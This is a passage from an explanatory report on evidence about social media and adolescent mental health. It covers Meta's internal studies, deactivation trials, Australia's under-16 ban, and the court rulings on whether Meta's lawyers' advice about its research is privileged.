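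The study covered one week away from Facebook, not Instagram, and the reported result does not separate teenagers from adults, so it adds less to the case about adolescents than headlines about "causal evidence" suggest. The decision to stop the research is harder to defend than the objection behind it, because a flawed first study of an important question is normally a reason to run a better one. If staff thought that expectations had biased the answers, they could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether only those who expected to feel better did. They could also have measured something less open to suggestion, such as sleep.

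### What vulnerable teenagers saw

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then manually classified samples of the posts these teenagers had seen over three months. This method avoids a weakness of the 2019 slides, which relied on teenagers' memory of what Instagram had shown them.

The researchers were looking for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content. According to Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), this meant posts that prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, passed explicit judgement on body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. The category is so broad that it would cover both a swimwear photograph and a post about starving oneself, though their effects on a reader may be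 very different.

"Eating disorder content" made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for the others, according to The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta*. 段, summarising the Reuters story in Chinese, adds that the unhappiest teenagers saw more posts with adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering. These posts made up 27% of their feeds, nearly twice the share for other teenagers.

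At least three things could explain the difference. Seeing these posts may make teenagers unhappy with their bodies. Teenagers who are already unhappy may look for such posts, as the researchers pointed out. Or the recommender system may respond when an unhappy teenager lingers over one such post by showing more, which makes the unhappiness worse. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the last two cases, though, the system is giving vulnerable teenagers more of what draws them, whatever first caused their unhappiness. A ranking score that rewards predicted engagement would do that unless another part of the score offset this effect.

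The posts did not break Instagram's rules, but Meta's advisers had recommended limiting such content, according to 段. Stone replied that the study showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer, and that the company was working to align what teenagers see with a PG-13 film rating. Facebook had considered a more direct remedy in its 2021 notes on the Instagram slides, which called it a promising idea to "jump in if we see people dwelling on certain types of content".

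The school districts also allege that the source code of Meta's ranking algorithm contains variables named "Had eating disorder" and "Had weight change". They add that Meta's proposed expert could not rule out that the company inferred these things about users and used them to target adverts. The names alone do not show how Meta used the variables, and a company could use the same information to keep dieting adverts away from someone who is ill.

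### Parental supervision

Meta has long offered parents tools to supervise their children's accounts, but Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that it carried out with University of Chicago researchers, found little association between how closely parents supervised and how well teenagers said they kept track of their own social media use. Teenagers who had been through more difficult events reported less control over their use. The plaintiff's lawyers presented the survey at the Los Angeles trial in February 2026.

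A weak association does not prove that supervision fails. Parents may step in mainly when a child is already struggling, which would hide any benefit, and teenagers may misjudge their own control. Meta would have to test its supervision tools on randomly chosen families to find out whether they work. Until someone does, there is little basis for making parents the main safeguard. The lawyer Meetali Jain criticised the August settlement on similar grounds, telling Bansal and Hendrix that it emphasised parental controls too much and design too little.

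### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

Public evidence from the other companies is more limited. The strongest document is an internal TikTok paper, which the school districts quote as stating that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental effects" and that such usage was "rampant" on TikTok. The stated finding is only an association, and the quotation does not show how TikTok measured compulsive use or whether the finding came from its own users or from published research.

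The districts cite a document about Snapchat's "addictiveness" and its effect on school performance, and another recording that Snap "saw peaks" of activity during the school day. Usage logs are good evidence that pupils had the app open when they were supposed to be in lessons, but they do not measure how much anyone's learning suffered. The YouTube papers the districts quote are about growth, and describe plans to "increase habitual users" and make YouTube "a daily habit". They are evidence of what the company wanted but not of harm, since a daily habit can be harmless.

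Instagram is not necessarily the most harmful of the four. Meta employed researchers to ask teenagers about their worst experiences, and a former employee then made many of the results public. A company that does less of this research produces less evidence of harm. The districts make this point themselves when they accuse Snap of "willful blindness" to harm as well as knowledge of it.

### Bias in what has become public

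As with the product tests, almost everyone who released these studies was arguing for a position. The research also focused on problems from the start. According to Raychoudhury, staff highlighted the worst results because their job was to find things to fix. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* lists 70 distinct recommendations from the leaked studies it reviewed, which supports her description of the research's purpose.

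The available company research can also understate harm. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that company lawyers had stopped some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. If so, the studies most likely to find serious harm may never have taken place, leaving no findings for a leak or court order to reveal.

These weaknesses matter more for some claims than for others. The school districts argue, among other things, that the companies failed to warn pupils and parents of known risks. A correlational survey can be good evidence for that claim, because if 13% of a company's youngest users report unwanted sexual advances in a week, the company has a risk to warn parents about, whatever the cause. Such a survey is much weaker evidence that Instagram made a particular girl depressed.

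Meta could best answer the causal question by showing fewer body-focused posts to randomly chosen teenagers and asking them, over several months, how they felt. This would combine two methods the company has already used. Its test of hidden like counts came close to this design, and in that test staff saw no change in overall wellbeing.

The August 2026 settlement may soon produce better data, because it gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Béjar wants independent researchers to measure what happens to young people on the apps, so that nobody has to rely on Meta's own figures.

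## What independent research says about social media and adolescent mental health

The most direct evidence of how social media affects mood comes from *deactivation experiments*, in which researchers pay randomly chosen people to leave a platform for a few weeks and compare their wellbeing with that of people who stayed. Most participants have been adults, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to adolescents.

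### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). They compared 580 people assigned to deactivate with 1,081 others, according to the summary in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020). Those who deactivated saw more of their family and friends, watched more television and still used Facebook much less after the payments ended. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

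Two far larger trials followed in 2020, as part of the same election project that tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone left for at least a week, both groups knew they were in a study about quitting, which made expectations alone less likely to produce a difference. At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

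Leaving Facebook improved this index by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, and after they adjusted for that number, the Instagram result could have been due to chance.

To illustrate the size of each effect, the last column shows how far it would move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people arranged from worst mood to best.

| Comparison | Size | Places moved |
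|---|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram, all adults | 0.041 SD better | 1.6 |
| Leaving Facebook, all adults | 0.060 SD better | 2.4 |
| Facebook's arrival at a US college | 0.085 SD worse | 3.4 |
| Leaving Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 SD better | 4.4 |
| Average psychological treatment, across 419 trials | 0.27 SD better | 11 |
| Change in the mental health of Americans aged 18 to 24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 SD worse | 14 |

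The average effect of leaving is equivalent to about four in 100 people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

The effects may be small partly because people replaced one app with another. Participants who left Instagram cut their use of it by 20 minutes a day and spent all of that time on other apps. Those who left Facebook cut their use by 37 minutes a day and spent about three-quarters of that time on other apps. The comparison groups spent nearly two hours a day across all social media apps. The Instagram trial therefore compares Instagram with other apps. If TikTok and Snapchat affect people in much the same way, the trial would show no effect even if all three were harmful.

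The result for young women attracted attention because it fits long-standing worries about Instagram. The estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups were only borderline significant. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited most. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part to the end, so those who did may be unusual in other ways too.

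Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for a week or more. The trials' average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with estimates from 0.02 to 0.47. The highest estimate came from a trial with only 140 people, and small trials often produce extreme results by chance. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a recent meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), reaches the conclusion in its title. It also cites an earlier review in which five of seven randomised trials found a significant reduction in depression. Some trials asked people to stop using a platform and others only to use it less, and neither approach has worked consistently.

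Studies without a randomised comparison group can make the benefits of a social media break look much larger. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-week break reduced symptoms of depression by 24.8% and of anxiety by 16.1% among 373 young adults. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people are more likely to try a detox when they feel bad, and bad spells pass. Total screen time rose slightly during the break.

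A trial called PeerScreen should reflect teenagers' lives more closely than most earlier trials, in which participants cut back on screen use without their friends. According to its published plan, *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, researchers will recruit 80 groups of friends aged 13 to 24 and ask half of the groups to cut back together for four weeks, limiting phone use to an hour a day and keeping screens out of the bedroom.

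### Self-control and the fear of missing out

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much social media use people would rather avoid. They paid some US smartphone users to cut down for a few weeks and gave others a tool for limiting their own future use. The people who were paid kept using social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Those given the tool limited themselves without being paid to, which suggests that they didn't trust themselves to stop. From these results and a model of habit, the researchers concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

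This supports the impulsive and reflective selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but it relies on a similar idea, because it treats what people plan in advance as what they really want. It measures unwanted use, not harm, and by its measure more than two-thirds of use is intended. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, most people who struggle with Facebook don't want to quit. They have narrower aims, such as scrolling less while still posting in a university group, or staying away during exams but not in the holidays.

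Other experiments measure how much money people would need to give up a platform. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), researchers list a series of cash offers for leaving Instagram for a month, and respondents accept or refuse each one. The researchers then pick one respondent in 100 and one offer at random, and carry out that person's choice with real money. This gives respondents a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who exaggerates their price risks missing an offer they would have been glad to take.

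In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that US college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. This suggests that many students use these apps because being the only one missing would be worse.

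This study is the best evidence against treating daily use as proof of benefit. A student who refuses $40 to leave Instagram seems to value it highly, but is partly protecting a place in a group that might be happier if nobody used Instagram. The study measures students' preferences rather than their mental health, and 13-year-olds or adults with fewer classmates to keep up with might answer differently.

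### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

A *natural experiment* uses a change that reached some people before others for reasons unrelated to their health. Facebook opened to US colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. If a score worsened by three points in the first group and one point in the second, the estimated effect of Facebook would be the two-point difference. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

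They found that Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 SD. Because Facebook became available to each college all at once, the estimate includes its effects on campus social life and on students who never joined. The estimate is only about 40% larger than the benefit to adults who individually left Facebook in 2020. If the collective harm were many times the individual harm, one might expect a wider gap. But the two studies cover different people and, as Allcott and colleagues point out, very different products. In 2005, Facebook had less than a hundredth of its later users and no news feed.

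If Facebook harmed students before it had a news feed to rank, engagement ranking can't have caused that harm. Braghieri and colleagues think students felt worse because they compared themselves unfavourably with others, which requires only profiles and photographs. Ranking might make such comparisons more frequent, but their study cannot show whether it does.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The first official results are in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which compares answers from the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and about three months after it began.

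| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said that children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Had used social media without their parent knowing | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing did not change. Too few children had left social media for these results to show that it is harmless. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, the average would rise by only 0.01 SD, because only about ten children in 100 lost one. That is far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. The study also had no comparison group, and the first survey took place around the end of the school year.

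Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Some had also moved to other services. The share who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, according to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*. The centre's researchers are the evaluation's academic partners.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ban's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with teenagers just over 16, who should be nearly identical apart from whether the law applies to them. The survey covered 408 young people after the ban, but only 87 were close enough to 16 for the main comparison. The ban appeared to cut the share who used social media every day by five percentage points, but the data were consistent with anything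 from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. The result therefore doesn't show whether the ban reduced daily use, although newspapers could easily have reported it as a failure of the ban.

Simple before-and-after figures from the same survey suggest there may be an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. Comparing teenagers on either side of their 16th birthday can also understate an effect, because friends in the same school year fall on both sides. If a 15-year-old leaves Instagram and the group chats less there, the 16-year-olds in the group are affected too.

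Jonathan Haidt, Zachary Rausch and Ravi Iyer, who support Australia's ban, stress that the companies have taken down 4.7 million accounts held by children under 16, in an article cited by Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* But one child can have several accounts and can open new ones. A press release for the Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia social media ban* (2026) reports that a majority of parents and children saw benefits for children's mental health. In the official survey, 11.5% of children said the ban had affected them positively, 19.9% negatively and 65.4% not at all. The two surveys covered different ages, and people can believe that a popular law has done more for them than it has.

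The fall in the share of children who think others are missing out may prove more important. If fear of exclusion keeps teenagers on these apps, a ban could work by weakening that fear. The eSafety Commissioner cautions that publicity about the law may explain the change. Further surveys at six, 12 and 24 months will show whether the change lasts and whether platforms have started to check ages properly.

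### Following teenagers for years

Surveys that follow the same teenagers can at least show whether heavy use comes before poor mental health. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne to compare those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one, based on their symptoms a year later. It adjusted for factors including earlier depression and anxiety, bullying, parental support, sleep and exercise.

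Heavy use was associated with 6.3 extra cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 teenagers. Based on the reported relative risk, that is roughly 28 cases per 100, compared with 22. For girls aged 12 and 13, the figure was 10.8 extra cases per 100, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 18.9. The results for anxiety were inconclusive.

The larger risk at 12 and 13 may not be due to age. All the participants were in the same school year, so they were 12 and 13 in about 2015 and 2016 and reached 17 around 2020. Changes in the apps over those years, or the pandemic, could look like an effect of age. Participants also estimated their own use, and 79% were missing at least one piece of data, which the researchers filled in statistically.

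An unmeasured cause, such as trouble at home that began during the year, could still produce both heavy use and depression. Allcott and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by analysing their own data as if they had not run an experiment. The standard methods gave results that were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes showed a benefit where the experiment had found harm. Surveys that question people only once are weaker evidence still. They usually link more time on social media to slightly worse wellbeing, but *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep* also cites studies that found no link or a positive one.

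### The dispute over size

Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his research colleague Rausch think the harm is large. They point out that depression and anxiety rose among teenagers in several countries in the early 2010s, especially among girls, as smartphones and social media spread. They add that many studies dilute the effect by combining social media with television and games, or girls with boys. They also argue that much of the harm is collective. When a whole school year socialises through phones, a girl who quits alone gains little and may lose her friends, so experiments on individuals will understate the benefit of everyone quitting.

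Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that the evidence doesn't support the claim that social media has caused an epidemic of teenage mental illness, and that teenagers who are already struggling tend to use social media differently. She worries that blaming phones will distract people from other causes of distress.

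Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski have mainly questioned the size of the effect. In a 2019 analysis of surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents, they found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Haidt's objection about dilution applies to this figure because it includes all kinds of screens. Orben and Przybylski do not rule out harm at particular ages. They co-authored a UK study, cited by Vijayakumar and colleagues, that linked social media use to lower life satisfaction in girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15.

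Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, doubts that experiments have shown any effect. His 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Rausch replied that he had combined breaks of a day or less with breaks of several weeks, and that people who have just quit may briefly feel worse. Their objection is reasonable, and the trials of a week or more that Allcott and colleagues reviewed show a modest benefit. But the objection would have been more convincing if Haidt and Rausch had set a minimum length for the breaks before anyone knew the results.

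The experiments make it unlikely that leaving one platform for a few weeks changes the average American adult's mood very much. They provide much less evidence about the effects on a class of 13-year-olds who have spent two years on several platforms at once. Haidt and Rausch are right that individual trials leave out collective effects, and the students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok support their argument. But this doesn't show that the collective effects are large. Neither does the rise in young Americans' distress, because many other things changed over the same years. The best tests would change social media use for whole schools or age groups, as Australia's ban could if platforms enforced it.

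Even a small effect can matter if it reaches nearly everyone. Susan Sawyer, one of the Melbourne researchers, told EducationHQ that social media may do less damage to each person than some other risks but affects more people. Suppose that 10% of a million teenagers have serious symptoms, and that everyone's mood then worsens by 0.06 standard deviations. If moods follow a bell curve, the share with serious symptoms rises to about 11.1%, or 11,000 more teenagers.

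### Small averages and serious harm

An average can also hide large differences between people. These three groups of 100 all have an average loss of 0.06 SD:

- All 100 people get worse by 0.06 SD.
- Six people get worse by a full standard deviation and the other 94 do not change.
- Twelve people get worse by a full standard deviation, twelve improve by half of one and 76 do not change.

If 100 people were lined up in order of mental health, a loss of one standard deviation would move someone from the middle to about 16th from the bottom. For some people, that could be the difference between coping and needing treatment. A small average effect can include losses this large for a few people, so a company cannot cite it as proof that its product seriously harms nobody.

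Critics cannot use the same average as evidence that a minority is badly harmed, because it fits the first group equally well. To show that such a minority exists, researchers have to find it, for instance by naming a vulnerable group in advance and testing whether its members benefit more than others from leaving social media.

Results are mixed on whether some people benefit more than others from leaving social media. In the 2018 Facebook trial, people who began with worse moods benefited more. The much larger trials of 2020 found no significant difference by initial mood or by how heavily people used the platforms. But those trials only compared one half of participants with the other, so a larger benefit to a very vulnerable 5% would not have shown up. The benefit to young women who left Instagram is the most promising finding, and it needs a trial designed to test it.

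### How this compares with the companies' findings

Independent and company research mostly found effects in the same direction. Meta's abandoned Project Mercury reportedly found that people felt less depressed and lonely after a week without Facebook, and outside researchers had published similar results since 2016. Meta objected that participants' expectations had biased the answers, but this objection applies less to the 2020 trials, in which all participants left for a while. The result for young women on Instagram is also consistent with the slides about girls and body image, although the trial measured mood and its youngest participants were 18.

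The clearest disagreement is between what users say Instagram does for them and what happened when people left it. In Meta's survey, far more of the girls who had felt sad said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. If that reflected Instagram's overall effect, people who left it should have become sadder, but in the trial they became, if anything, slightly happier. Teenagers may differ from the adults in the trial, but its result is a reason to distrust such survey answers.

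For some harms, the companies' surveys are better evidence than trials that measure average mood. Some of Instagram's youngest users reported unwanted sexual advances, which would barely show up in the results of such a trial. Most of those users might still say they were happy "often", but that would not make the advances acceptable.

Deactivation experiments also cannot show which part of a platform is responsible for any effect, because people who leave lose the ranking, the notifications and their friends' photographs together. Removing the part that looks most harmful may not help. When researchers hid toxic posts, participants became more anxious and depressed. To learn whether engagement ranking harms teenagers, researchers would have to change only the ranking and measure teenagers' mental health for months.

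## How company lawyers shaped internal research, and how courts ruled

Researchers would need a social media company's help to change only the ranking of teenagers' feeds on its platform and measure the effect. Company lawyers can influence whether such research goes ahead, which questions it covers and how staff describe the results. Lawsuits have exposed some of this influence at Meta. Courts in Washington and California examined the same four documents and disagreed about whether Meta may keep its lawyers' advice on research secret.

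### What privilege covers

In a US lawsuit, each side normally has to give the other its relevant documents, however embarrassing, during *discovery*. *Attorney–client privilege* lets a client withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. This encourages clients to tell their lawyers the truth, which gives the lawyers a chance to talk them out of breaking the law. A related rule protects *work product*, the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

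When the client is a company, the privilege belongs to the company, not the employee who spoke to the lawyer. It can also cover messages in which one employee passes a lawyer's advice to another. But it protects communications and not the facts they contain. If researchers survey young users, find that 13% received unwanted sexual advances, and email the figure to a lawyer for advice, the company may be able to withhold the email but not the survey.

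A company that withholds documents as privileged has to list them in a *privilege log* and describe each one well enough for the other side to assess the claim. If the company hands over a document it considers privileged by mistake, it can *claw back* the document, and the other side must stop using it until a judge decides whether it is privileged.

The judge can read a disputed document privately, or *in camera*, and the threshold for this is low. In another suit against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* requires only enough facts for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the review may reveal evidence for the crime-fraud exception.

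The *crime-fraud exception* removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. A client who confesses to a past fraud and asks for a defence keeps the privilege. One judge applied the exception to a former chief executive's dealings with a lawyer and ordered the lawyer to give documents to a grand jury, in a case that later reached the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York.

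### The four documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Between March and August 2025, the District's lawyers told Meta that four of the documents it had given them seemed to contain legal advice, and Meta clawed the documents back. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that Meta could not withhold them. She read them privately and, on 23 October 2025, ruled for the District.

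All four contain messages between Meta researchers, dated from November 2022 to July 2023. Williams described them in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*:

- In Documents 1 and 2, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable. The reason given was that government investigators could use the research against Meta.
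- Document 3 concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- Document 4 recounted advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which the researchers planned to give to executives.

Williams wrote that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research. These words come from messages in which researchers described the lawyers' advice, and the advice itself may have been less blunt. But Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate.

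Judge Williams rejected two of the District's three arguments. The District first argued that Meta's privilege log described the documents so poorly that Meta had lost the right to withhold them. Williams agreed that the log was inadequate. But she had read the documents herself, and both sides accepted that they generally contained privileged communications, so she assumed that privilege applied unless Meta had waived it or an exception removed it.

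The District also argued that Meta had *waived* (given up) the privilege, which a company can do by revealing part of a lawyer's advice to gain an advantage in a lawsuit while hiding the rest. The District pointed to an October 2021 interview in which Meta's head of global affairs denied that the company commissioned research and then buried it when the results were unwelcome. It also said that, in sworn pretrial testimony, researchers had contradicted their own messages. Williams found no waiver, because neither the interview nor the testimony had disclosed specific legal advice. Under this rule, a company can publicly deny burying research and still keep its lawyers' advice on the subject confidential.

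### Why Williams applied the exception

D.C. law has a two-part test for the crime-fraud exception. The client must have consulted a lawyer to get help with a crime or fraud, and must have misused the lawyer's advice or services. Williams relied on earlier rulings that extend the exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system".

The dates were important to her reasoning. The federal cases about social media and teenagers were before one judge by 6 October 2022, and the earliest of the four documents dates from five weeks later, so Meta's lawyers were advising researchers to change their work when plaintiffs were already suing over its subject. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in those cases.

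*Probable cause* means reasonable grounds for belief, the standard police must meet to get a search warrant. It does not require proof that misconduct is more likely than not. Williams added in a footnote that she had not been asked to decide whether Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to engage in a crime, fraud or misconduct.

According to Law360's *In re* page on the federal litigation, plaintiffs asked for sanctions the day after the ruling on the ground that Meta had "likely" engaged in crime, fraud or misconduct when it modified its research. That is a stronger claim than Williams's finding of probable cause, and Williams did not establish which research Meta had modified.

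According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), Meta said the messages reflected "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that it had not deleted or destroyed any research findings. Lawyers could still have changed what researchers set out to study or what they told executives. Meta asked Williams to reconsider her ruling. The District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, defended it and stressed that several states had been investigating Meta at the time, according to Hughes's *DC judge correctly ruled Meta likely violated crime-fraud exemption, DC AG says* (2025).

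Williams refused on 5 January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She also gave a new reason: the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud.

### Two California courts disagree

The federal cases are in *multidistrict litigation*, in which one judge handles the stages before trial for many lawsuits that raise a common question. On 12 January 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who oversees discovery there, ruled on the same four documents.

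The plaintiffs told Kang that Meta's lawyers had encouraged *spoliation*, the destruction or improper alteration of evidence. He accepted that a client could lose privilege over advice to destroy evidence or irreversibly change it, but he did not find that this had happened. Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* quotes his reasoning document by document.

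Documents 1 and 2 concerned the wording of the proposal for Project MYST, Meta's survey on parental supervision. Staff discussed changing the wording but "ultimately" did not, and Meta had already given the plaintiffs seven versions of the study. Document 3 was about redesigning the same project, and its two redacted chat messages did not mention changing or destroying evidence. For Document 4, the slides did change over time, and the messages referred to several edits that Meta's lawyers had suggested. But Meta still had the earlier versions, although it had not handed them over.

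Kang ordered Meta to produce the versions from before the lawyers' advice. The plaintiffs could then compare them with the later ones and show a jury what had changed, without seeing what the lawyers had said. His ruling was conditional on Meta producing those versions, so the plaintiffs could ask again if Meta failed to do so or if the versions did not exist.

State attorneys general tried again to overcome Meta's privilege claims, this time over a slide deck that in-house lawyers had urged the company to alter. In an order of 18 May, unsealed in June, Kang held that an employee's messages with the lawyers were privileged and that the crime-fraud exception did not apply. But he again ordered Meta to hand over more versions of the slides, including the original, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

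The Los Angeles state court, which handles a separate group of cases, ruled on the four documents on 15 January 2026. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish the findings, as long as the company does not destroy evidence about the research or conceal it in litigation. Plaintiffs may tell a jury what the research found, how its direction changed and that Meta did not publish it, but not what legal advice may have prompted those decisions.

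The public account of that ruling comes mainly from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta. The Chamber is the country's largest business lobby, and NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Meta. They chose which passages of the ruling to present, but these state the rule clearly and include the part that favours plaintiffs.

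### The appeal in Washington

Meta asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the District's highest court, for a *writ of mandamus*, an order that would have forced Williams to withdraw her rulings. Courts grant such writs only in exceptional cases. The party asking for one must show that its right to relief is "clear and indisputable", not just that the judge got the law wrong, as it would in an ordinary appeal.

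The court denied the petition on 16 July 2026. It found that Meta had not met this standard, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that they did not "see an adequate basis for mandamus relief". Williams's orders therefore stand, but the court could deny the petition without deciding that her reading of the exception was correct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also describes the ruling this way, saying that the court found no clear and indisputable error in what the Chamber calls an "expansion" of the exception.

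### Why the judges differed

| | D.C. Superior Court | Federal court in California | Los Angeles state court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct that would remove privilege | Crime, fraud or other serious misconduct, including obscuring liability | Destroying evidence or altering it irreversibly | Destroying evidence or concealing it in litigation |
| What the judge considered besides the documents | The parties' written arguments | Sworn statements from employees, and answers about earlier versions | Further material from both sides |
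| Did the exception apply? | Yes | No | No |

Kang attributed part of the disagreement to each court applying the law of its own jurisdiction, and he noted that the D.C. test differs from the one that binds federal courts in California. The standard of proof can also differ. The Chamber and NetChoice cite a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the exception must be more likely than not to apply.

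The judges also disagreed about what would count as wrongdoing. Kang found no spoliation, because evidence that Meta still held and could produce had not been lost. Williams did not require any loss, and it was enough for her that lawyers had advised changes to limit liability while lawsuits were under way. Under Kang's test, she would have needed to know whether the earlier versions still existed, which her October order does not address.

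Kang asked the parties questions and accepted sworn statements, including Meta's evidence that its lawyers had never told the employees concerned to delete or alter research data, results or conclusions. According to the Chamber and NetChoice, Williams refused to consider additional evidence of this kind. She could have considered it without believing it. A ruling that the messages "speak for themselves" is less convincing when their meaning depends on what happened to the study proposal and the slides.

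Williams's second reason, unlike her first, needs a link between the legal advice and the fraud, because the exception requires the advice to have furthered the fraud. Researchers' messages suggesting that Meta knew of a danger to teenagers may be good evidence that it misled the public, but they do not by themselves establish that link. The Chamber and NetChoice say that Williams did not connect the company's internal messages with any misleading statement to users. Such a connection could exist, for instance if lawyers had research rewritten so that executives could truthfully deny having seen a finding, but plaintiffs would have to show it.

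### Sattizahn and the lawyer with a business hat

Jason Sattizahn, a former virtual reality researcher at Meta, testified to the Senate in September 2025. He said his team had found children in Germany receiving demands for sex acts and nude photographs in Meta's virtual worlds, and that Meta had told the team to erase the evidence.

Meta dismissed the allegations as a false narrative built on selected leaks. It said that it had never banned research on young people and had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual reality division on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. We cannot tell from that number what lawyers removed from the studies. Meta also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13. That could justify deleting a recording of a particular child, but if Meta also deleted an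 anonymous note that the problem had occurred, the law would not explain why.

In August 2026, four states planned to call Sattizahn at the Oakland trial to testify that in-house lawyers had pressed him to change his findings. Meta asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the multidistrict litigation, to exclude his conversations with the lawyers as privileged. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she refused to exclude them as a group and said she would rule on each one separately.

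She explained that privilege covers a lawyer's legal advice but not a lawyer's business advice, even about risk. Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit distinguish the two by the primary purpose of the communication. She said she would not enforce a claim of privilege over instructions that "a lawyer with a business hat on" had given Sattizahn to change things. In her view, a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice.

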